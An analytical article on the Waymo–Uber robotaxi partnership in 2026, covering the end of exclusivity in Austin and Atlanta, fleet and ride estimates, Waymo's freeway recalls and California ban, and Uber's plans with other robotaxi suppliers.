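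Some of the friction came from the way the companies had divided the work. Waymo complained about dirty cars and poor routing, which were Uber's responsibility in Austin and Atlanta. In Phoenix, Waymo dispatched its own cars and almost certainly cleaned them, so the operational quarrels that the Financial Times described are a poor explanation for what happened there. The companies also disagreed about how states and cities should regulate robotaxis, and that disagreement could have affected the partnership in all three cities.

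### Khosrowshahi's reassurance

On Uber's earnings call on 5 August, an analyst asked Khosrowshahi about the press reports. "Waymo is a very, very important partner of ours," he said, according to Uber. He called Waymo's service "a terrific product" and said the companies were still working together very well on the ground.

Khosrowshahi then said, "We believe we'll continue to operate next year in those marketplaces." The contract already covered all of that year, 2027. The investors who had sold Uber's shares in July were presumably worried about 2028 and later. Khosrowshahi made no prediction about those years, but he did say that Uber wanted to make sure it was "not dependent on one partner".

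His praise for the partnership on the ground is hard to reconcile with the complaints in the Financial Times. He may have been thinking of the local teams, who can get along while their head offices argue about money. He also had an obvious reason to sound calm in front of investors.

Uber's shares fell 4.8% that day too, so the two falls are easy to confuse. CNA's *Uber doubles down on robotaxi plans, shares fall on weak profit forecast* attributed the August fall to Uber's forecast of 84 to 88 cents of adjusted profit per share for the next quarter, below the 89 cents analysts had expected.

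### The November announcement

Mawakana confirmed the January 2028 date, which had previously come from Uber, in an interview that Bloomberg published on 4 November, the day Uber released its third-quarter results. According to Infobae, a Waymo spokesperson said in July that riders should have a choice in how they experience the technology, and that offering them Waymo's app was part of the company's vision of reaching riders everywhere.

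Her stated reason was that customers were asking for a more consistent experience and that booking through a partner had been "a little bit of a crapshoot", InsideEVs reported.

The inconsistency was real but not new. Waymo had agreed to put its cars on an app that mixed them with human drivers, and had told customers in advance that it couldn't promise them a driverless car. Uber says it also offered a dedicated robotaxi option, which Waymo declined. Uber's position was that this decision was entirely Waymo's, according to Montenegro in *Waymo To End Uber Partnership And Launch Standalone App In 2028*.

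Waymo may have had a sensible reason to decline. If everyone who wanted a robotaxi could insist on one, a few hundred cars might not have been enough, and customers would have waited a long time. Uber's system avoids this by offering a Waymo mainly to people already near one. But Waymo will have the same problem on its own app unless it adds cars, so the wish for consistency probably does not fully explain its decision. It also stands to gain the commission and a direct relationship with its customers.

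Mawakana's complaint applies even better to Phoenix, but people there could avoid the problem by opening Waymo's app.

### What ends in January 2028, and what ends in May?

News reports differ on what Waymo has announced. InsideEVs wrote in one article that Waymo would "exit its partnership with Uber" in January 2028, and in another, *Uber Wants Thousands Of Robotaxis By 2027. Waymo Is Already There*, that Waymo planned to end its "exclusive deal" that month. Waymo's cars would leave Uber's app if the partnership ended, but customers could book them through both companies' apps if only the exclusivity ended.

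The second account is almost certainly right. Uber said in July that Waymo would open its app alongside the existing service, and that the current fleet would stay on Uber until at least May. According to Vimal's summary of the Financial Times report, Waymo also plans to offer both at first, as it does in Nashville, where people can book a Waymo through either Waymo's app or Lyft's. In the published remarks from November, Mawakana explains why Waymo wants its own app but doesn't say that it will take its cars off Uber's in January. Observer also noted that the end of exclusivity does not establish when all Waymo rides would leave Uber.

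Most of the detail comes from Uber, which would prefer people to believe the milder version. But Waymo has not contradicted that account, and would have to break or renegotiate the contract to remove the current fleet before May.

The two dates therefore mean different things:

- In January 2028 Waymo can start taking direct bookings in Austin and Atlanta. Uber loses its exclusivity but keeps the current fleet.
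- In May 2028 the contract expires. Waymo's cars can stay on Uber after that only if both companies agree to a new arrangement.

According to Montenegro, Uber told TechCrunch in November that it intended to keep offering Waymo's cars after the exclusivity ended, for as long as both companies agreed. Waymo has not ruled out a complete separation. Outsiders cannot yet know whether the cars will still be on Uber in June 2028, and the companies may not know either.

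The end of exclusivity would also free Uber, whose spokesperson said in July that the change would "allow us to launch with other AV [autonomous vehicle] providers in those cities." This implies that Uber can't offer robotaxis from Waymo's rivals in Austin and Atlanta, just as Waymo can't sell rides there without Uber. From January 2028, someone who requests an UberX in Austin might get a Waymo, another company's robotaxi or a human driver.

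That would improve Uber's position in any talks about a new contract. At present, if Uber refuses Waymo's terms in Austin, it has only human drivers to offer. With another supplier in the city, it could ask for a larger share of the fare or insist on paying less of the fleet's upkeep. It would have only about four months between the two dates to show that the other supplier's cars were good enough, although it can prepare before January and said that it would.

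Waymo will have to prepare too. If the current fleet stays on Uber until May, Waymo will need other cars for its own customers in January and somewhere to charge and clean them. It already had both in Phoenix. For the new cars, it could open its own depots or pay a contractor such as Avomo.

By May 2028, Waymo should be in much the same position in Austin and Atlanta as it was in Phoenix in May 2026, with its own app open to everyone and a contract with Uber about to expire. The Phoenix contract was not renewed, which is a discouraging precedent for Uber. The precedent is not very strong, though, because Waymo will have had its own customers in the two cities for only a few months, and Uber will be supplying riders for hundreds of Waymo's cars, compared with a dozen in Phoenix.

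## Can each company do without the other?

Waymo could do without Uber's app more easily than Uber could do without Waymo's cars. Only about an eighth of Waymo's fleet works on Uber, but those cars are probably most of Uber's fully driverless vehicles. Uber's overall business hardly depends on Waymo yet, though, because human drivers provide nearly all its rides.

### How big is Waymo?

Waymo had about 4,000 cars in the autumn of 2026. Mid-year figures range from "more than 3,000" to 4,000, but they are compatible. The most exact comes from a June safety recall of the whole fleet, 3,871 cars, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). News reports rounded this to "nearly 3,900" or "nearly 4,000". The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) used "more than 3,000" for an earlier recall. A recall can include test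 cars, so fewer than 3,871 may have been carrying passengers.

Waymo does not publish its fleet size by city, but Bloomberg compiled estimates, which *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) reproduced on 1 September. The table shows the service areas converted to square miles.

| Metropolitan area | Waymos | Service area (square miles) | Where people book |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | more than 1,200 | 330 | Waymo |
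| Los Angeles | more than 900 | 120 | Waymo |
| Phoenix | more than 500 | 350 | Waymo |
| Austin | more than 300 | 150 | Uber |
| Atlanta | more than 200 | 100 | Uber |
| Miami | more than 200 | 100 | Waymo |
| Nashville | more than 100 | 60 | Waymo or Lyft |
| Dallas | 100 | 50 | Waymo |
| Orlando | more than 50 | 60 | Waymo |
| Houston | more than 50 | 50 | Waymo |

The fleets in these ten areas total more than 3,600 cars. San Antonio and Denver had dozens each, which brings the total close to the recall figure. Waymo also opened in Tampa and San Diego on 1 September. Counts of its markets in November range from 13 to 15.

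In November Waymo said it was giving "over half a million" rides a week. It had used about the same figure in June, so the real number may be much higher. California's regulator publishes an exact count for the state, which came to about 357,000 rides a week in September, as Hubbard reported. Rides in cities outside California have to be estimated.

| Where | Cars | Rides per car per day | Rides per week |
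|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2,100 | 24 | 357,000 |
| Phoenix | 500 | 23 | 80,500 |
| Austin and Atlanta | 500 | 27 | 94,500 |
| Newer cities | 600 | 12 | 50,400 |
| Total | 3,700 | 22 | 582,400 |

The Phoenix rate is from mid-2025. The last two rates come from Uber. According to aktiencheck.de's *Uber Quartalszahlen* (2026), a German investors' report, Uber said in November that daily trips per vehicle are "in the high twenties" for robotaxis on its network and in the low double digits for cars in the markets Waymo and Tesla opened this year.

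If those rates are right, Waymo gives about 580,000 rides a week, which fits the figure of "over half a million". Uber's two cities would then account for about a sixth of Waymo's rides and an eighth of its cars.

That would be a large, sudden loss, but Waymo would keep the cars. After January 2028, when it can take direct bookings in Austin and Atlanta, it could also try to win back the same riders.

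### How Waymo opens cities without Uber

Outside Austin and Atlanta, Waymo can hire a fleet company to run its depots while keeping its own app and customers. The fleet manager Moove runs the depots in Miami, and the car-rental company Avis runs them in Dallas. In Nashville, Waymo has a non-exclusive deal with Lyft, so Waymo can also sell rides on its own app.

Riders are harder to replace than depots. Uber's figures suggest that a Waymo in a new city makes fewer than half as many trips a day as one on Uber. But Uber is comparing cities that opened this year with Austin and Atlanta, which opened in 2025. The gap seems to close with time, since Waymo's cars in California make about 24 trips a day without Uber, only slightly fewer than the high twenties for cars on Uber.

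Waymo can probably do without Uber for now. It borrowed $5 billion in September to pay for expansion (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). In late October it added nearly 250 square miles of service in a week, across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Its service in those places does not depend on Uber.

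Waymo's targets are much more ambitious. The news site Semafor, citing people familiar with the plans, reported in October that Waymo wanted 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. The first target looks very unlikely, because Waymo would have to add about 4,000 cars in ten weeks after adding only a hundred or so between June and October. To add another 12,000 in 2027, it would need to average 33 a day.

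Waymo also planned to be in more than 20 cities by the end of 2026, including London and Tokyo, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. It was in 15 markets at most in mid-November, which left about six weeks to open the rest. But even if Waymo misses these targets by a wide margin, Uber's share of its fleet will shrink unless the fleets in Austin and Atlanta grow as fast as the rest. The 500 cars in those two cities would be 5% of a fleet of 10,000.

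### Recalls and freeways

The biggest obstacle to Waymo's growth in 2026 was its software. By May it had recalled more than 3,500 cars after one entered a flooded road in Texas. Others had become stuck in floods in Atlanta and San Antonio, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo pauses freeway rides to improve response in construction zones*. A robotaxi recall usually means a software update, so the cars need not be off the road for long.

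Freeways have proved more difficult. Waymo began carrying passengers on them in late 2025. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymos in the Bay Area drove past traffic cones into closed freeway lanes, according to Freedom Bunker. Waymo suspended freeway rides and then recalled its whole fleet. In its recall filing, Waymo said the cars could put too much weight on avoiding other hazards or could fail to recognise a construction zone.

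Waymo updated the software and returned to freeways on 29 July, starting in Phoenix, but the fix did not last. On 5 November three Waymos entered a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Officers had to block it with their cars.

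On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, barred Waymo's cars from freeways there. DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept driving into active construction zones, quoted in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). The order has no end date, and Waymo must show the department that it has corrected the problem before its cars can return to the freeways.

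The DMV has no power outside California, but Waymo suspended freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Rides on ordinary streets continued, and Waymo kept testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel.

Nobody was hurt in the November construction-zone incident, and Waymo's crash record is still much better than that of human drivers. But crash statistics leave out near misses, which matter to construction workers in a closed lane. The same fault also returned within four months of a recall, which makes the next fix harder to trust.

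The suspension affects longer trips most. A 20-mile ride takes 20 minutes at 60 miles an hour and 40 minutes at 30, and the slower ride delays the car's next pickup. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told The New York Times that losing freeways is "a real problem for the airport business".

Uber could help Waymo here. Someone in Austin who needs to take the freeway can still make the trip quickly on Uber, because the app can send a human driver. That helps the rider more than it helps Waymo, though, since Waymo earns nothing from the human driver's trip.

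### Has Uber found a new partner in Phoenix?

When the Phoenix partnership ended, Uber said it was preparing to launch another company's robotaxis there, but did not name the company, Reuters reported. As of 5 December 2026, neither the company's name nor a launch had been publicly announced.

Phoenix does not seem to have been a high priority for Uber. On 5 August, five weeks after that promise, Khosrowshahi told analysts that launches were coming in the Bay Area, Las Vegas, London, Tokyo and Zagreb in the rest of the year, according to Uber. He added that there might be more, so leaving out Phoenix does not prove that Uber had dropped or delayed its plans there.

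Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, is a plausible candidate to replace Waymo on Uber in Phoenix. In March it said it would start testing in Phoenix and open a fleet command hub in Arizona. Two days later it agreed to put its cars on Uber, according to CNA's *Zoox and Uber tie up to deploy robotaxis on ride-hailing network*. But that deal named only Las Vegas and Los Angeles, and Uber has many other partners.

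Uber may not be in a hurry, because it says its business in Phoenix is doing well. In *Q2 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026), Khosrowshahi wrote that Uber's "category share" in Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco was higher than a year earlier, even inside the areas where robotaxis operate. If so, Uber gained share in Waymo's three largest markets with almost no robotaxis of its own.

He gave no figures, however, and did not define the category. Uber could have gained share from Lyft while Waymo was growing too. Uber had also cut prices in Los Angeles and San Francisco, using money it saved on insurance, and its trips there grew faster than in the rest of the country. The gains may therefore have come more from cheaper rides than from any weakness in Waymo's service.

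### What Uber has, and what it has ordered

Uber's announcements about robotaxis involve very large numbers, but most of them describe cars that do not yet carry anyone.

| Vehicles | Number | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Waymos in Austin and Atlanta | more than 500 | September 2026 |
| Fully driverless vehicles on Uber | about 700 | expected by the end of 2026 |
| Fully driverless vehicles on Uber | more than 2,000 | expected in 2027 |
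| Lucid cars | at least 35,000 | over several years |
| Rivian cars | up to 50,000 | first cities expected in 2028 |
| All partners' commitments to Uber | about 120,000 | "over the coming years" |

Uber (2026) gave the forecasts of 700 and 2,000 with its results on 4 November. It has not said how many of the 700 vehicles are Waymos. If it counts them all, and Bloomberg's estimates are right, Waymos make up more than 70%, leaving fewer than 200 vehicles for all of Uber's other partners worldwide.

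For Uber to reach 2,000 robotaxis in 2027 without more Waymos, its other partners' combined fleet would have to grow from fewer than 200 cars to about 1,500. This is possible, since Waymo's Austin fleet tripled in a little over a year, but several companies would have to expand quickly, and so far only Waymo has done that on Uber.

Uber's robotaxi service was live in seven cities in August, and the company aimed for as many as 15 by the end of the year. But Khosrowshahi counts launches with a human operator in the car as well as fully driverless ones, so a newly added city may not have driverless rides yet.

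Some launches have also been delayed. In August Khosrowshahi still expected Lucid's cars, with Nuro's software, to start in the Bay Area in 2026, but that launch has slipped to the first quarter of 2027. Zoox's cars joined Uber in Las Vegas in November, though the companies had planned to start in the summer.

If Lucid delivers only its minimum, it and Rivian could supply up to 85,000 of the 120,000 cars, or about 70%, so Uber is relying heavily on two carmakers. Lucid has a new chief executive who is cutting costs, and in August an analyst asked Khosrowshahi whether Lucid could deliver. He replied that Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, a big shareholder in both Lucid and Uber, continued to back Lucid. The fund's money makes Lucid less likely to run out of cash, but can't guarantee that the cars will arrive on time.

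### Where the $10 billion goes

Uber expects to commit more than $10 billion to robotaxis over several years. It is using some of the money to buy shares in companies that make self-driving software, usually in stages as the companies meet agreed milestones. In return, Uber gets early access to their cars. The rest goes towards depots, property and commitments to buy vehicles, which give carmakers enough certainty to build them. In April the Financial Times estimated the split at more than $2.5 billion for stakes and more than $7.5 billion for fleets, as Observer noted.

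Khosrowshahi said a Lucid robotaxi could cost $70,000 to $80,000. At $75,000 each, 120,000 cars would cost $9 billion, not including depots. That is more than the Financial Times' figure for fleets, so Uber will probably need other investors to own many of the cars. Uber says it wants this, but it plans to keep the cars on its own balance sheet at first because nobody knows what a used robotaxi is worth.

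Uber has to spend very little of this money soon. Even buying all 2,000 of the cars it expects in 2027 would cost about $150 million. Uber's chief financial officer, Balaji Krishnamurthy, told analysts in November that he expected to use limited capital in the near term, according to Zacks' *UBER Q3 Earnings Call Highlights AV Expansion and Mobility Challenges* (2026). Uber could afford to move faster, with free cash flow of $10.4 billion in the previous 12 months, but it is short of working robotaxis.

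### Will driverless technology become a commodity?

Uber's shares were about 20% lower in early November than at the start of the year, which *Uber Quartalszahlen* attributed to fear of Waymo and Tesla. An aggregator like Uber does well when many suppliers need its customers. If the companies with the best robotaxis sell rides only on their own apps, Uber will be left with slower or less reliable cars, and with human drivers who cost more. Its rivals could then take its customers or force it to cut fares.

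Khosrowshahi expects that no single company will control driverless technology. He compares it to AI, where several companies now compete at the top and free models have followed, although a few years ago many people expected one model to win. He expects different robotaxi companies to do best in different places. Driverless technology would then be a commodity that buyers could easily get from another supplier, while the app with the customers would stay valuable.

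He had some evidence for this in August. The chipmaker Nvidia had just released a self-driving model that others can build on, Zoox had received approval to expand, and the British company Wayve had obtained licences for its cars in London. Uber is also sending out hundreds of cars with sensors to collect driving data for its partners, which should help the weaker ones catch up.

Khosrowshahi partly acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. An app can switch from one AI model to another in an afternoon, but a new robotaxi supplier needs cars, depots and permission to operate in each city. He also noted that AI companies sell directly to the public, and he expects robotaxi companies to do the same while also putting their cars on Uber. Waymo did both in Phoenix until its arrangement with Uber ended.

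The numbers do not yet support him either. At the end of 2026, Waymo will have at least 20 times as many driverless cars as Uber's other partners together have on its app, if the estimate of fewer than 200 for those partners is right. Some of them have more cars elsewhere, so the comparison measures Uber's supply, not the quality of their technology. Waymo's trouble on freeways could help them catch up, but it could also mean that autonomous driving is harder than Uber hopes, since Waymo has the most experience and still can't reliably recognise a row of cones.

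Uber has more time than one might guess from its share price, because its total trips would barely change if Waymo took all of its cars off Uber tomorrow. At 27 trips a day each, 700 robotaxis would make about 130,000 trips a week. That is roughly one in 2,400 of the approximately 312 million weekly trips Uber handles, including deliveries.

Waymo's own 580,000 weekly rides equal about 0.2% of Uber's trips worldwide. With 20,000 cars each giving 22 rides a day, Waymo would provide about 3.1 million rides a week, or 1% of Uber's total. But the competition is concentrated in particular cities. Waymo had won a fifth of ride-hailing trips in its San Francisco service area by mid-2025, and it is expanding in large American cities where Uber can charge high fares.

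Uber is likely to face an awkward period around 2028. Its contract for Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta expires that May. Nvidia's partners are due in Los Angeles and San Francisco in 2027, and Khosrowshahi expects the first Rivian robotaxis in San Francisco and Miami sometime in 2028, but those launches would not replace Waymo's cars in Austin or Atlanta.
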